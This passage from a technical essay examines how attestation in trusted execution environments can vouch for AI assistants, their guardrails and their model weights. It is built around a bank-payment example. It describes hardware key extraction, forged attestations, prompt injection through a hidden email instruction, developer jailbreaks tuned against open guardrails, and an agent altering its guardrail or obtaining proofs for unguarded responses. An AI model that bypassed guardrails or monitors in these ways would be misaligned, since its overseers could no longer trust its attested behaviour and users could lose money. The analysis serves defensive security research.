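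In the bank example, part of the safety layer would still work. The permission check is ordinary code on the phone, so a forged server could not raise the €200 limit, but it could still invent a €190 invoice. The guard model on the phone might catch this, but it checks only the draft answer, and a polite request to pay a plausible bill doesn't look harmful.

Protecting Intel's provisioning key would not be enough to stop the attack, because the interposer can also be used to steal an application's own secrets. Chuang and colleagues showed this by attacking Secret Network, a blockchain system that uses SGX to keep its contracts confidential. All of its validating computers share one master key. The researchers extracted a different key from one computer's enclave and used it to obtain the master key, without attacking Intel's attestation keys. An AI service that shared one decryption key among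 thousands of servers would have the same weakness, whereas each of Apple's nodes has its own key.

### The result on AMD's processors

AMD's newest server processors, the Zen 5 generation of its EPYC line, hide the ciphertext of encrypted memory from the hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines. AMD added this protection, called ciphertext hiding, after researchers used the hypervisor to watch encrypted memory. An interposer can still read the ciphertext from the wires. Chuang and colleagues used one to extract signing keys from a virtual machine running OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. OpenSSL's code was designed to run for the same length of time whatever the key, which prevents timing attacks but doesn't protect against an attacker who can observe the encrypted memory.

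These keys belonged to software inside the virtual machine. The poster on TEE.fail describes no theft of AMD's own attestation key, so the AMD result is narrower than the Intel one. It shows that operators can steal secrets from a protected machine, but not that they can fake one from scratch. But if a service identifies itself with a key held in that machine, stealing the key may be enough to impersonate the service.

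Other researchers did reach AMD's attestation root, on the older EPYC Milan chips. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how they used only software to run their own code on the chip's security processor and read out the seed from which the chip derives its attestation key. A policy that assumes key theft requires physical access is therefore too optimistic, at least for Milan.

### The argument that physical attacks are out of scope

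Neither chipmaker plans to fix TEE.fail. Intel says the research doesn't change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for offering no mitigation. Intel has also indicated to the researchers that no update can change how its current processors encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* considers waiting for better hardware unrealistic as of 2026.

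The chipmakers' position makes sense for some threats. An outsider would have to get past a data centre's guards, switch off the right server, fit the interposer and take over the server's operating system. A remote hacker can't fit an interposer, even after taking over the operating system. For a customer who trusts the data centre's owner but worries about hackers, other customers or a careless administrator, the TEE still provides most of the protection it should.

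It doesn't work for a customer who uses attestation to avoid trusting the operator, because the operator owns the building, employs the guards and controls the operating system. Chuang and colleagues found that many services use TEEs for this purpose. Some blockchain networks let anyone join with a machine in any location, including a spare bedroom, as long as its attestation is valid. Several have since begun to check where a machine is. In wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), a copy of an Ars Technica article, a security veteran named Moore says he is surprised that the chipmakers exclude physical access "when it's the entire point".

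The researchers say that users of TEEs must make sure they trust their cloud. This advice is sound, but it gives up much of what attestation was supposed to provide, because the customer has to trust the operator's physical security and honesty, and attestation protects only against everyone else.

Google counts the physical security of its data centres among its service's protections, and its auditors accept that Google as a whole could get at the data. Google already had this ability before TEE.fail added a cheap way to do it.

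Apple's use of Google's data centres is a harder test, because Apple promises users that nobody else can see their data, and another company now holds the machines. Apple says it doesn't rely on TEEs alone. It also requires the host's software to be attested and published, so the changed kernel that TEE.fail needs should be visible. If devices check the hardware ledger, they should also reject a key stolen from a server outside the fleet. Both defences look well suited to this attack, but they are still only designs, and Apple had promised more technical detail for later in 2026. Apple also keeps the attested keys in a separate virtual machine that takes no outside input. This protects them from malicious requests, but not from an interposer if that virtual machine uses the same kind of encrypted memory.

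### Which assistants use the affected chips

| Service | Hardware | What TEE.fail showed |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute on Apple's own nodes | Apple chips | Nothing, since the researchers did not report testing them |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud | Intel with TDX, Nvidia GPUs, Google's Titan | Theft of Intel's provisioning key; use of a GPU attestation from another computer |
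| Google's Private AI Compute | AMD with SEV-SNP; TPUs with Titan | Theft of keys from an AMD virtual machine; nothing on TPUs or Titan |
| A language-model front end built on dstack | Intel with TDX, Nvidia GPUs | Attestation passed with no TEE in use |

Only the last row describes a service that the researchers showed they could break. They did not attack Apple's or Google's assistants, and both companies have defences that dstack's users may lack.

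Google's exposure to this attack depends largely on where the front end's private key is stored. According to Anderson and colleagues, it stays in Keystore, so an interposer on a front-end server could not copy it, although the user's data would still pass through that server's memory. Google itself says it provisions a secret key to servers that pass attestation. If that key is in the AMD processor's encrypted memory, an attacker with an interposer might be able to steal it and pose as the front end.

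Meta also uses SEV-SNP, for WhatsApp. According to the copied Ars Technica article, Meta said it has additional protections to stop a TEE.fail attacker from impersonating its servers, but did not dispute that the attack could extract secrets from the AMD chip.

These results don't apply to the owner's phone. Chuang and colleagues tested Intel and AMD server processors with DDR5 memory in removable modules, and phones have no such modules to put an interposer under. A phone's TEE may have comparable weaknesses, but finding them would require different equipment.

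## Attesting the safety software: Proof-of-Guardrail

Even a genuine server attestation covers only the software that the TEE measured. The bank's claim C concerns the declared model and safety software, so the TEE has to measure both. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) have the TEE measure a guardrail, which is software that screens an AI agent's requests, tool calls and answers.

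Jin and colleagues consider a chatbot that someone other than the user runs. The developer advertises a guardrail but may have switched it off, and users can't tell. Sahara AI, the company behind much of the work, gives a fictional example on its project page, *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents, and What (Not) to Trust from It*. The maker of a finance assistant promises fact-checked answers, but hidden instructions tell the assistant to promote the maker's own shares, and no fact-checker is running. An honest developer could disprove such suspicions by publishing the whole agent, but many developers treat their instructions as trade secrets. Jin and colleagues therefore attest the guardrail and leave the agent private.

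### What the enclave measures

The researchers used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run tools and answer messages on its developer's behalf. They ran it in a Nitro Enclave, a locked-down virtual machine that Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers as a TEE. The AWS hypervisor measures the enclave and signs its attestations.

1. The developer loads a wrapper program, f, which contains the open-source guardrail, g, and its settings. The hypervisor hashes f to produce the measurement m.
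2. The developer then loads the private agent, A, which m does not cover.
3. A user sends a request, x. The wrapper runs the agent and applies the guardrail to its inputs, tool calls and output, which results in a response, r.
4. The wrapper computes d = Hash(x, r) and asks for an attestation that contains both m and d.
5. The user checks the signatures up to AWS's root certificate, compares m with the value expected for the open-source wrapper, and recomputes d from the request and the response.

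To keep the agent from bypassing the guardrail, the wrapper runs a small server inside the enclave and makes it the agent's only route to the language model.

The value d ties the proof to one request and one response. If the developer changes a word of the response afterwards, the hash no longer matches. Including the request matters because "Yes, that's safe" may be a correct answer to one question and a dangerous answer to another. But the researchers' demonstration on the messaging service Telegram leaves the request, x, out of d, so its proofs cover only the response.

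To prevent replay, the proof also needs a fresh challenge. AWS provides an optional field for one, but the decoded example on Sahara AI's page has only a timestamp. When d covers the request, a verifier can put the challenge there. The bank could do this and treat the payment order as the response. It would then learn that the approved guardrail code had handled this particular order, which Android's attestation can't show.

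The verifier also has to compare the right measurements. According to AWS's *Cryptographic attestation*, PCR0 covers the whole enclave image, PCR1 covers the kernel and startup files, and PCR2 covers the applications. Sahara AI tells users to check PCR2. Checking only PCR2 isn't enough, because a developer could alter the kernel to interfere with the guardrail without changing PCR2. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) recommends checking all three. It also reports that someone could move bytes between neighbouring parts of an image without changing PCR0, although Trail of Bits knew of no way to exploit this.

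### The models and the cloud provider

The main model, GPT-5.1, runs outside the enclave, and the wrapper calls it through an API, an interface for sending requests to another company's service. Llama Guard 3, the guard model in the content-safety tests, also runs outside the enclave, and the wrapper calls it through a service called OpenRouter. The proof therefore covers the code that calls each model and acts on its reply, but not the weights that produced the reply. Attesting the weights requires a separate method.

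| Part | Where it runs | What a valid proof shows |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper and guardrail code | In the enclave | The exact code |
| Kernel and startup files | In the enclave | The exact code, if the user checks PCR0 or PCR1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Outside | How the wrapper calls it |
| GPT-5.1 | Outside | How the wrapper calls it |
| The developer's agent | In the enclave, loaded later | Nothing about its contents |

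Jin and colleagues let each verifier decide whether to trust these outside services. They suggest the wrapper could require a particular certificate for each API, which would show that it had reached the genuine service. This is weaker evidence when the service is a router that forwards requests to other companies. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that such a router decrypts each request before opening a second connection to the model's provider, so it can read or rewrite everything that passes through it. If a malicious router changed the guard model's verdict from "unsafe" to "safe", the wrapper would let the response through and the enclave would still produce a valid proof.

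Xie and colleagues built a router that runs its message-handling code in an enclave. The router has 851 lines of trusted code, adds about six milliseconds per request, and blocked all four kinds of tampering they tested. But they assume the model's provider is honest. The guardrail's developer could avoid the router by running Llama Guard inside the measured enclave, although Llama Guard would take at least 4 gigabytes of memory.

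Trust in the attestation rests entirely on AWS, which owns both the servers and the attestation key. Trail of Bits contrasts this with Intel's SGX, where Intel controls the key and a separate cloud company may control the machine. If AWS acts maliciously, the attestation can no longer be trusted. Jin and colleagues argue that relying on a cloud provider the developer already uses avoids the need for another organisation to audit the guardrail. This is convenient for the developer, but the user may have had no say in choosing the provider.

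The arrangement does have one advantage over the services that TEE.fail threatens. Jin and colleagues want to guard against a dishonest developer who rents a server, not the company that physically controls it. This developer can't open the machine and attach an interposer.

A developer's employees may still be able to bypass a sound attestation. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2026) describes enclaves that use keys held by AWS's key management service. An insider with the right permissions can use the same keys directly through the service without changing the enclave's code, so attestation still succeeds. If an assistant encrypted a customer's emails with such a key, a valid proof of its guardrail wouldn't show that the emails were private. Trail of Bits also advises developers to consider AWS's own insiders as possible attackers.

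### Tests and costs

Jin and colleagues simulated three kinds of tampering. Verification detected a changed line of guardrail code in 10 of 10 trials, a changed byte in the attestation in 100 of 100, and a changed response in 100 of 100. These results are good evidence that they implemented the checks correctly, but little evidence of how the system would handle harder attacks. Changing hashed or signed data should always make these checks fail, and the researchers did not try to fool the guardrail or attack it from inside the enclave.

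The enclave slowed both the guardrail and the agent, mainly because of encryption and the extra steps to reach the network. Besides Llama Guard, the researchers tested Loki, a tool that searches the web to check claims in an answer.

| Task | Without a TEE | With proof-of-guardrail | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard check | 421 ms | 547 ms | 30% |
| Response in the Llama Guard tests | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38% |
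| Loki fact check | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 28% |
| Response in the Loki tests | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 25% |

Creating an attestation took another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5. In total, a user would wait about one second longer for a response with a Llama Guard check and about five seconds longer with Loki. These are averages, and individual times varied widely.

The enclave server cost $0.192 an hour, or about $138 over a 30-day month. A small server that can run OpenClaw without an enclave costs $0.0104 an hour, or about $7.50 a month. The enclave server costs so much more because the enclave has to hold the whole guardrail system in memory, including a Linux kernel. This might be too expensive for a hobbyist's chatbot, but a bank could easily afford it for an assistant that makes payments.

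### A valid proof from an unreliable guard

The guardrails made many mistakes. On ToxicChat, a dataset of real conversations between people and AI systems, Llama Guard missed 46% of unsafe content (a recall of 0.54). The missed content could still pass with a valid proof, because the guardrail did run.

It also raised many false alarms. Its precision for unsafe content was 0.59, so 41 of every 100 items it flagged were safe. Loki caught 81% of the false statements in its tests but rejected 39% of the true ones.

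False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 payment orders are fraudulent and that the bank's guard model has the same error rates as Llama Guard had on ToxicChat. It would catch 54 fraudulent orders, miss 46, and block 11% of the honest ones, or about 11,000. That is about 200 honest orders blocked for each fraudulent one, and some of the affected customers would look for a way to turn the guard off. ToxicChat doesn't test for fraudulent invoices, so the real error rates could be much better or worse. The bank would have to measure them itself, because the attestation contains no information about accuracy.

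### Why jailbreaks and prompt injection leave the measurement unchanged

A jailbreak is an input worded so that a model ignores its limits or a guard model fails to recognise harmful content. To see why attestation doesn't detect one, consider what goes into the two hashes:

m = Hash(f)

d = Hash(x, r)

A developer can put a jailbreak in the private agent's instructions, and a user can put one in the request. Neither changes f, so m keeps its approved value. If a harmful response gets through, the wrapper computes d from it as it would from a harmless one, and the signature, measurement and commitment are all still correct.

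The design also makes jailbreaks easier for a dishonest developer. Users can only check m against code they can inspect, so the guardrail has to be open source. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the developer can study it for weaknesses. The developer can try different wordings in private, then deploy one that works. If each wording had an independent 46% chance of getting past the guard, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of five attempts would work. Real attempts aren't independent, since a guard that rejects one wording will often reject a similar one, but the developer can keep trying with little effort.

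In prompt injection, the attacker is usually a third party. Suppose the owner asks the assistant to pay this month's bills, and an email contains a hidden instruction to send the money to a different account. The approved wrapper runs, the guard model does not flag the payment order, and the bank receives a valid proof. The proof commits to the owner's request and the payment order, but not to the email, which the assistant fetched while working.

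*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes that funding agencies attest the model that scores applications. The signed record includes hashes of the original application and of a cleaned version, so an auditor could later see which document reached the model. The system also reports any suspicious text it finds. Bicakci accepts that new ways of hiding instructions may still get past the cleaning, and that attestation "does not certify that the model made a good decision".

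*TessPay* (2026), a design for paying AI agents, goes further and claims that running an agent in an attested TEE makes injection attacks "materially harder to execute without detection". This is plausible for an attack that modifies the agent's software but unconvincing for hostile text in an email, because the TEE protects the program that reads the email, and that program still runs as written.

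A simple rule against outside influence wouldn't work either. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) points out that a useful agent has to let untrusted text affect its actions, for example by paying the amount stated on an invoice. The paper proposes comparing the agent with a reference agent that makes exactly one payment, to the payee and for the amount on the invoice. This would expose an injected second payment, but not an invoice that was fraudulent from the start, because the reference agent would pay that too.

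### An agent that can run commands beside the guardrail

Proof-of-guardrail also depends on preventing the unmeasured agent from changing the guardrail's code. The hypervisor hashes the wrapper when the enclave starts, and the developer then loads the agent into the same enclave. OpenClaw can run tools, and if a tool lets it execute arbitrary commands in the enclave, it may be able to alter the running guardrail. The measurement would stay the same because it describes the program as the developer loaded it.

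The agent might be able to obtain a genuine-looking proof without altering the guardrail. The enclave contains a server that accepts data, such as a response, and returns a signed attestation for it. The proof would look genuine even if the agent sent this server a response that had never passed through the guardrail. Jin and colleagues' software normally prevents this by having the agent's responses come from the guarded model server, but that protection would fail if the agent could run arbitrary commands.

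*ClawGuard*, Jin's announcement of the prototype, says that the assurance assumes no such commands can run inside the enclave, and lists stronger restrictions as future work. The paper suggests limiting the developer's contribution to instructions and other text that the enclave can't execute. This would remove the most direct attack, but also much of the freedom that makes OpenClaw useful. Another option is to run the agent's tools in a separate virtual machine and leave only the guardrail and the attestation server in the enclave. The proof would then show that a response had passed through the guardrail, but the guardrail could no longer control tools that the agent used without going through it.

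### Checking the private agent as well

A developer could include the agent in the measurement too. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) compares the model, the tools and a hash of the instructions with approved values before each run, and blocks the run if anything differs. These checks cover more of the assistant than Jin and colleagues' measurement does. But they are ordinary comparisons within a simulation, and no hardware signs the result, so a remote bank would have no reason to believe it.

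Signing the agent's hash would let the bank verify that the agent hadn't changed since some earlier date, but not that the secret instructions were harmless. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a possible solution in which a language model inside a TEE inspects the private code and scores it. The TEE then signs the score together with the code's hash, so users can rely on the inspection without seeing the code.

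The inspecting model is vulnerable to the same trick as the assistant, because a developer can hide instructions to it in the code's comments. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) acknowledges this but notes that the hostile text becomes part of the signed transcript. The developer also has to plant the text before the inspection starts, and the verifier can instruct the inspecting model to look for signs of it. These constraints make cheating riskier for a developer with a reputation to lose, but they don't make the score reliable.

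### Attesting conduct

Another approach is to attest what the agent does. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS, a system built for agents on shared scientific computing clusters. The concern is an agent that has valid credentials but follows hostile instructions from a file or a compromised tool.

Each agent gets a profile that lists the files, network addresses and tools it may use and how much data it may send. A monitoring program in the Linux kernel records the agent's relevant actions, and a collector signs a report of them every second. A central verifier compares the reports with the profile. The verifier can slow the agent down, remove its access to shared files, suspend it, or stop it and revoke its credentials, depending on how serious the violation is.

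AEGIS detected four kinds of attack in all three trials of each, after about 500 milliseconds. This delay mostly reflects the set-up, because the researchers started each attack halfway through a one-second reporting interval. With ten-second intervals, detection took five seconds. In a controlled version of the tests, the profiles and related checks caught three of the four attacks. Catching the fourth required a list of known injection patterns, which is off by default.

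The system raised no false alarms in 42 legitimate actions. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since a system with a 7% false alarm rate would also raise none in 42 independent actions about 5% of the time.

For the bank, AEGIS mainly adds the ability to catch an approved agent doing something it has no permission to do. If the assistant read an email and then opened the owner's password file, the report would show the violation even though no software had changed. Proof-of-guardrail would show it only if the guardrail detected the problem.

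But AEGIS detects violations after they begin. In the trials, the median amount of data that left the machine before detection ranged from 50 to 519 bytes, depending on the attack. A payment order could fit in 519 bytes. To deal with this, the bank could hold each payment for a few seconds until it received a clean report covering the moment the assistant sent the order.

The profile is harder to get right. Li and colleagues say that an action the profile doesn't forbid isn't a violation, and they recommend human review of profiles for high-security uses. If the profile permits payments of up to €200, paying a fraudulent €190 invoice is within its limits. *AI Identity* (2026) says more generally that neither a TEE nor an audit log can verify that an agent's intent was legitimate.

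AEGIS also depends on a trustworthy kernel, collector and job scheduler, so an operator who controls the kernel could make AEGIS leave out anything the verifier would object to. Sokolov finds the same weakness in signed action logs. Li and colleagues assume an honest operator whose agent reads hostile text, while Jin and colleagues assume a dishonest developer. A bank worried about both threats would need a hardware attestation of the kernel and the collector before relying on the reports.

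*Proof of Execution* (2026) proposes combining an action's authorisation, its effect and the preceding history in one record. This could help settle a dispute about who approved a payment, but it would not stop the assistant from making the payment if the owner had authorised something as broad as "pay my bills".

### What proof of execution is still good for

Jin and colleagues anticipate the objection that a proof of guardrail shows very little about safety. They say developers should not advertise it as a proof of safety, because users may trust an agent more than it deserves. They defend it because it removes false claims about which safety measures are running. This lets honest developers distinguish themselves from those who only claim to use a guardrail, and lets users compare agents on that basis.

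Proof-of-Guardrail is a reasonable defence against neglect and low-effort dishonesty. In the ToxicChat tests, a developer who secretly switched off Llama Guard would have let through all unsafe items instead of 46%. A proof that the guardrail ran would prevent that, provided the outside API really used Llama Guard. It offers much less protection against a developer willing to spend time on a jailbreak.

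The benefit also depends on which guardrail the developer proves was run. Jin and colleagues expect most users, who can't assess the code themselves, to rely on a community's judgement based on research and attempts to break each guardrail. The bank has an easier task because it can choose a guardrail, test it on real and fraudulent payment orders, and accept only that guardrail's measurement. If the guardrail later turns out to be easy to jailbreak, the bank can remove the measurement from its reference values and require a better version.

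## Attesting the model on the device: AttestLLM

The guardrail proof in Jin and colleagues' prototype left out the weights of both models, because the models ran on other companies' servers. The phone assistant is easier in one respect, since its main model is a file on the phone that a hash could identify. But a boot attestation does not cover that file if the phone downloads it separately from the operating system.

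Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs language models in server enclaves, describes the same gap in data centres. An enclave's attestation covers its state at launch, but the enclave reads the weights from disk after launch.

### How Android phones store their built-in models

On most flagship Android phones, a system service called AICore runs Gemini Nano, Google's small language model. According to Google's developer documentation, AICore has no direct internet access. It downloads models through a separate open-source app, Private Compute Services. Only a full system update can change the list of packages that may connect to AICore, but the model itself comes through Private Compute Services.

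File sizes also show that the weights are stored outside the app. Bayton's *AICore*, a catalogue entry based on data from contributing phones, lists the package at 1.4 to 5.4 megabytes. Android Central's *Google finally explains why the AICore app is eating up your storage* reports that some users have found AICore taking up as much as 11 gigabytes. Google says storage can grow while AICore updates to a new model in the background. The model can therefore change without any change to the operating system.

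Google's *Private Compute Services* lists an ordinary download route for resources such as updated models, and a "Protected Download" route that supports checks against a public log of official releases, similar to Apple's log for its servers. Google's *Evolving Verifiable Trust* extends such logging to the company's Android apps released after 1 May 2026 and to the system modules that Google updates separately. Its list of covered software doesn't include model files.

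A model's maker can also sign the weights. Google (2025) recommends this and says a signature lets users trust a model if the infrastructure that trained it was not compromised. However, a signature alone is not enough for the bank, because last year's model, with poorer safety training, still has a valid one. The bank also has to know which version is on the phone.

All these checks help the phone reject a forged download. The bank benefits only if the phone includes the result in something its protected hardware signs.

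### Hashing the whole file or checking it in blocks

The most direct method is to hash all the weights when the assistant loads them. In *PAL*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) took about 27 seconds to hash a 15-gigabyte model on a server, using SHA-256 in Python. At that speed, about 0.55 gigabytes per second, hashing the assistant's 4-gigabyte model would take about 7 seconds, or about 15 on a phone that hashed half as fast.

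An owner might accept that delay once a day, but not before every payment. A hash taken in the morning also doesn't guarantee that the phone uses the same weights in the afternoon. To save memory, software often maps a large file instead of loading it all. The operating system then reads each part when it is needed, and may later discard that part and read it again. Someone who changes the file between the hash and a later read avoids the check.

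Checking blocks as the phone reads them closes this gap. The method uses a Merkle tree, a hierarchy of hashes with a single root hash at the top. Suppose the maker divides the 4-gigabyte file into blocks of 4,096 bytes:

1. The maker hashes each of the roughly 977,000 blocks.
2. A hash takes 32 bytes, so 128 hashes fit into one new block. The maker packs them in groups of 128 and hashes each group.
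3. The maker repeats this until only one hash, the root, remains. That takes three levels of hash blocks, with about 7,630, 60 and 1 blocks.
4. When the phone reads a block of weights, it hashes that block and follows the tree up to the root. If any hash on the way doesn't match, the phone refuses the block.

The tree adds about 32 megabytes, or 0.8% of the file, and the phone can keep most of the tree in memory. The phone hashes the file as it reads it, so the model can start before the whole file has been hashed.

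Tinfoil's *Attestation architecture* describes a working server version. A configuration file contains the root hash of the weights, and the kernel's startup command contains the hash of the configuration file. The processor measures the kernel and the command when the enclave starts. A Linux component called dm-verity then checks every block the enclave reads against the root hash. Because the attestation covers both the root hash and the code that enforces it, it also covers 4 gigabytes of weights that the enclave hasn't yet read.

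A phone maker could do something similar, since Android already uses dm-verity to protect its system partitions. It would have to store only the 32-byte root hash on a protected partition, not the whole model. Each new model would still need a new root hash, delivered through either a small system update or a signed list of approved hashes that the phone checks.

Both methods depend on the kernel, and neither checks the weights again once they are in memory.

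### Checking watermarks in a few layers at a time

*AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to check the model repeatedly while it runs. The method is meant to help phone makers stop resellers and others in the supply chain from replacing a built-in model with an unauthorised one. A replacement could behave unsafely and damage the maker's reputation, or use hardware the maker optimised for its own model.

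AttestLLM leaves the model in ordinary memory and has the phone's TEE check samples of it. Running the whole model inside the TEE would be simpler, but Arm's TrustZone, the TEE in most phones, offers only 10 to 32 megabytes of secure memory, and the assistant's model is at least 125 times as large. The TEE could process the model in small pieces, but when Zhang and colleagues tried this, each token (a word or part of a word) took on average 473% longer to generate with 4-bit models and 626% longer with 8-bit models.

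A language model consists of a stack of layers, each of which transforms a list of numbers, called activations, and passes the result to the next. Before the phone goes on sale, its maker adjusts the weights of every layer slightly to embed a watermark, a secret string of bits averaging 20 per layer. For layer i, the maker minimises

|WMᵢ(M′ᵢ(Aᵢ₋₁)) − Bᵢ| + α‖M′ᵢ − Mᵢ‖²

Here Mᵢ is the original layer, M′ᵢ is the watermarked one, and Aᵢ₋₁ is a saved input from a secret set of trigger texts. WMᵢ is a secret matrix that converts the layer's output into bits, and Bᵢ is the watermark those bits should match. The first term makes the watermark readable. The second penalises changes to the weights to preserve the model's quality, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

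Because the maker saves the input to each layer, the TEE can test one layer without running those before it. On the phone, a check works as follows:

1. A timer in the TEE requests a check after a set number of tokens.
2. The TEE picks k layers at random, and the operating system copies them into protected memory.
3. The TEE decrypts the saved inputs, runs them through the copied layers and reads out the watermark bits.
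4. If every bit matches, the model carries on. If any bit is wrong, the TEE resets the phone.

A hypervisor beneath the operating system monitors the memory assigned to the model. It should block execution if that memory changes, and stop the model if the TEE receives no response in time.

### How long an altered layer can escape

If a model has M layers, an attacker has altered t of them and the TEE samples k per round, the chance of escaping r rounds is

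P = (C(M − t, k) / C(M, k))ʳ

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If one layer of a 32-layer model is altered and each round samples four layers, the attacker has a 28/32, or 0.875, chance of escaping one round. The chance of escaping ten rounds is 26%, and it falls below 1% after 35 rounds, which is 1,750 tokens at one check every 50 tokens.

| Altered layers (of 32) | Chance of escaping one round | Chance of escaping ten rounds | Rounds to get below 1% | Tokens, at one check per 50 |
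|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5% | 26% | 35 | 1,750 |
| 2 | 76% | 6.6% | 17 | 850 |
| 4 | 57% | 0.4% | 9 | 450 |
| 8 | 30% | 0.0005% | 4 | 200 |

Zhang and colleagues suggest intervals as short as 50 tokens where privacy is critical, but their default is 100, which doubles the figures in the last column. In their example, a 36-layer model has four altered layers and four sampled ones, and the attacker has about a 0.7% chance of escaping detection throughout a 1,000-token conversation.

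These numbers should reassure the bank about a reseller who alters the phone permanently, since the new owner will generate a few thousand tokens within days, but less so about an owner who alters one layer for a single payment. At the shorter interval, a payment order of 100 tokens would face two checks, and the alteration would have a 77% chance of escaping both. The bank would then depend on the hypervisor to detect the change in memory.

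### What the tests found

Zhang and colleagues tested 4-bit and 8-bit versions of six models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Phi-4 families, with 1 billion to 15 billion parameters. Every layer of the watermarked models passed, while none of the layers in the unwatermarked versions did.

The watermarks barely affected quality. Average accuracy on four standard tests changed by 0.09% for the 4-bit models and 0.15% for the 8-bit ones. On an eight-core Arm board running Android 13, the checks slowed generation by 9.3% for the 4-bit models and 8.3% for the 8-bit ones, and raised energy use by about 7%. This overhead is modest for a phone and much lower than that of running the model inside the TEE.

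However, the researchers got these results by giving the TEE 512 megabytes of memory, rather than TrustZone's 10 to 32. They did this with a protected virtual machine, which Android's hypervisor isolates from the main system. They needed the extra space because one layer of a 4-bit, 8-billion-parameter model takes up roughly 125 megabytes, assuming its 32 layers are equal in size. Phones without such a virtual machine couldn't run AttestLLM as tested.

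AttestLLM considers three kinds of attack but tests only one by experiment. The researchers retrained an 8-bit Llama model on ToxicChat, the dataset from the Llama Guard tests. When they altered four of the model's 32 layers, only those four failed attestation. When they retrained all 32, every layer failed.

For the other two attacks, AttestLLM gives arguments instead. To forge the watermark, an attacker would need the encrypted keys and would have to find the weights in a memory layout that the phone has shuffled. To show the TEE the approved model while running another, an attacker would have to get past the hypervisor. Both arguments are reasonable if the system beneath the model is sound, but neither replaces an attempt by a skilled attacker.

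### When the operating system lies

AttestLLM assumes that the operating system is trustworthy and correctly reports which memory pages hold the model. A reseller who swaps one file might leave the operating system intact, but the phone's owner may alter it, and malware that has taken over the kernel will. A compromised operating system could keep two models in memory, report the approved one's pages as the assistant's model, and generate answers with the other. Two 4-gigabyte models would fit into the test board's 16 gigabytes of memory.

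Even with AttestLLM, claim C depends on claim B. The phone's boot chain has to establish that the kernel and hypervisor are genuine, and both have to stay uncompromised afterwards. AttestLLM also assumes that nobody can manipulate the TEE, but a flaw in the boot ROM could undermine that assumption too.

A trustworthy operating system makes part of AttestLLM unnecessary. If the system reports its memory accurately, it could also hash the model as it loads, and the hypervisor could block later changes. This would detect any altered weight, including changes that a watermark check can miss.

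The watermark condenses a layer with over 200 million parameters into about 20 bits, so a very large number of different layers would produce the same bits. Unwatermarked models matched 55% to 81% of the bits. In the test that retrained the whole model, about 85% of the bits still matched, so an average layer had lost only about three of its 20. The retrained model failed attestation because AttestLLM requires every bit to match.

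A smaller edit might lose none, and it would then pass however many rounds of checks the TEE ran. Zhang and colleagues did not test edits designed to weaken a model's safety training while changing as little as possible. An attacker without the keys couldn't tell in advance whether such an edit would pass, but the phone's owner could try one, wait to see whether the phone reset itself, and try another.

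A more exact alternative would keep AttestLLM's sampling and replace the watermarks with hashes. The maker would store one reference hash per layer, or 1,024 bytes for 32 layers, and the TEE would hash the four layers it picked. SHA-256 processes its input in small pieces, so even TrustZone's limited memory would be enough. Hashing four layers, about 500 megabytes, would take 0.9 seconds at the server speed above. If the phone generated ten tokens a second and ran a check every 100 tokens, the checks would add about 9% to generation time, similar to AttestLLM's overhead.

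That estimate ignores the time needed to move data into the TEE, and a phone may hash more slowly than a server. Zhang and colleagues compared AttestLLM only with running the model inside the TEE, so their results don't show whether watermarks are faster to check than hashes. A watermark suits their aim of showing whose model is running. The bank wants to know whether the running model is exactly the one that somebody tested, and a hash is better for that.

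AttestLLM also acts only on the phone, where it either lets the model run or resets the device. For the bank to rely on AttestLLM, the TEE would have to sign the result of recent checks together with the bank's challenge. The guard model would need its own checks.

### Tying a model to its test results

Even with an exact hash, the bank learns only that the phone has a particular file. Someone still has to decide whether to approve that file, usually based on tests. The maker could test a careful model and then publish the hash of a different one, or report a better score than the model achieved.

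Property attestation addresses this by signing a statement about how a result came about. In the version that Chantasantitam and colleagues define for evaluations, a TEE runs the test itself. If M is the model, T its tokenizer (which splits text into the units the model reads) and D the test data, the claim is

score = Eval(M, T, D)

The signed evidence contains the hashes of M, T, D and the score. A verifier who knows the approved hashes can confirm which model got which score on which test without seeing the weights or the test questions.

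*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model's maker and an auditor can do this without trusting each other. The maker doesn't want to hand over its weights, and the auditor wants to keep the questions secret so that the maker can't train the model on them.

1. A TEE starts from a published software image, creates a key pair and attests to both the image and the public key.
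2. The maker and the auditor check this attestation. The maker then encrypts the weights for the TEE, and the auditor encrypts the test code and data.
3. The TEE runs the tests in a sandbox, an isolated area where hostile code can't interfere with the measurements.
4. The TEE signs a statement that links the hashes of the model, the test code and the data to a single result, and publishes it in a transparency log.
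5. When a user later sends a prompt, another TEE checks that the model it has loaded has the same hash. It returns the answer with a signed statement that covers the model, the prompt, the answer and the test result.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B, about the size of the phone assistant's model, and ran 500 prompts from each of three tests. The prototype worked but was slow, because AWS's enclaves had no access to a GPU. It processed 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a GPU, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. Most of that 48-fold difference comes from using an ordinary processor instead of a GPU; the enclave itself roughly doubles the cost. Each model version needs testing only once, so a phone maker could afford this for a small model.

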